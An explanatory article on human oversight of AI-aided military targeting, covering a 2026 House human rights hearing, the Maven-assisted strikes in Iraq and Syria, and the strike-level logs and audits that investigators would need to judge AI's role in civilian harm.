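On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. The hearing record also includes +972's Lavender investigation.

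Their warning fits the experiments in which people reversed correct answers after a machine disagreed. But it is expert judgment, and the list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir who could have described how approval works in practice. Some members of Congress are more confident, including Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, who said he was sure there is a human in the loop during strikes. But the headline of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that lawmakers responsible for overseeing the military lacked basic information about AI's role in Iran.

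### The records that would settle more of this

Public records can show roughly how many targets a force attacked, that it had a given system at the time, and, where outsiders can investigate, how many civilians died. They rarely connect a particular output of the system to a particular death.

In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a report on a Latvian news site, the military acknowledged that its strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. The military also said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike.

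Four kinds of record would answer most of the open questions.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Use log: the software, version and output behind each target | Which strikes AI influenced, and how |
| Approval log: what each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |
| Rejected recommendations, with reasons | How often people stopped a mistake |
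| Expected and confirmed harm for every strike | Whether harm per strike rose or fell |

None of these is enough alone. If officers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may be approving almost anything. An audit of a random sample could show which. If it found that 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers should have rejected about 100. AI-aided strikes might also kill more civilians than others only because staff use the software more in towns, so investigators would have to compare strikes on similar targets in similar places.

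Congress has begun to ask for some of this. A June 2026 draft amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require a report on AI errors, including false positives and false negatives, and their consequences. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to two reported failures, Minab and an interdiction mission that US forces reportedly aborted because AI had generated false intelligence. Nobody has independently established AI's role in either case.

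The Pentagon can report harm strike by strike when the law requires it, as it did for Yemen in its annual report to Congress. It has become less open elsewhere. Oladipo notes that US Africa Command has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates for Somalia. Some targeting records have to stay secret, but inspectors with security clearances could examine the logs and publish totals.

People who believe AI protects civilians need these records as much as its critics do. If software spots a child in a courtyard and an officer cancels the strike, the child won't appear in any casualty count. Only a log of cancelled attacks would show what the software had done.
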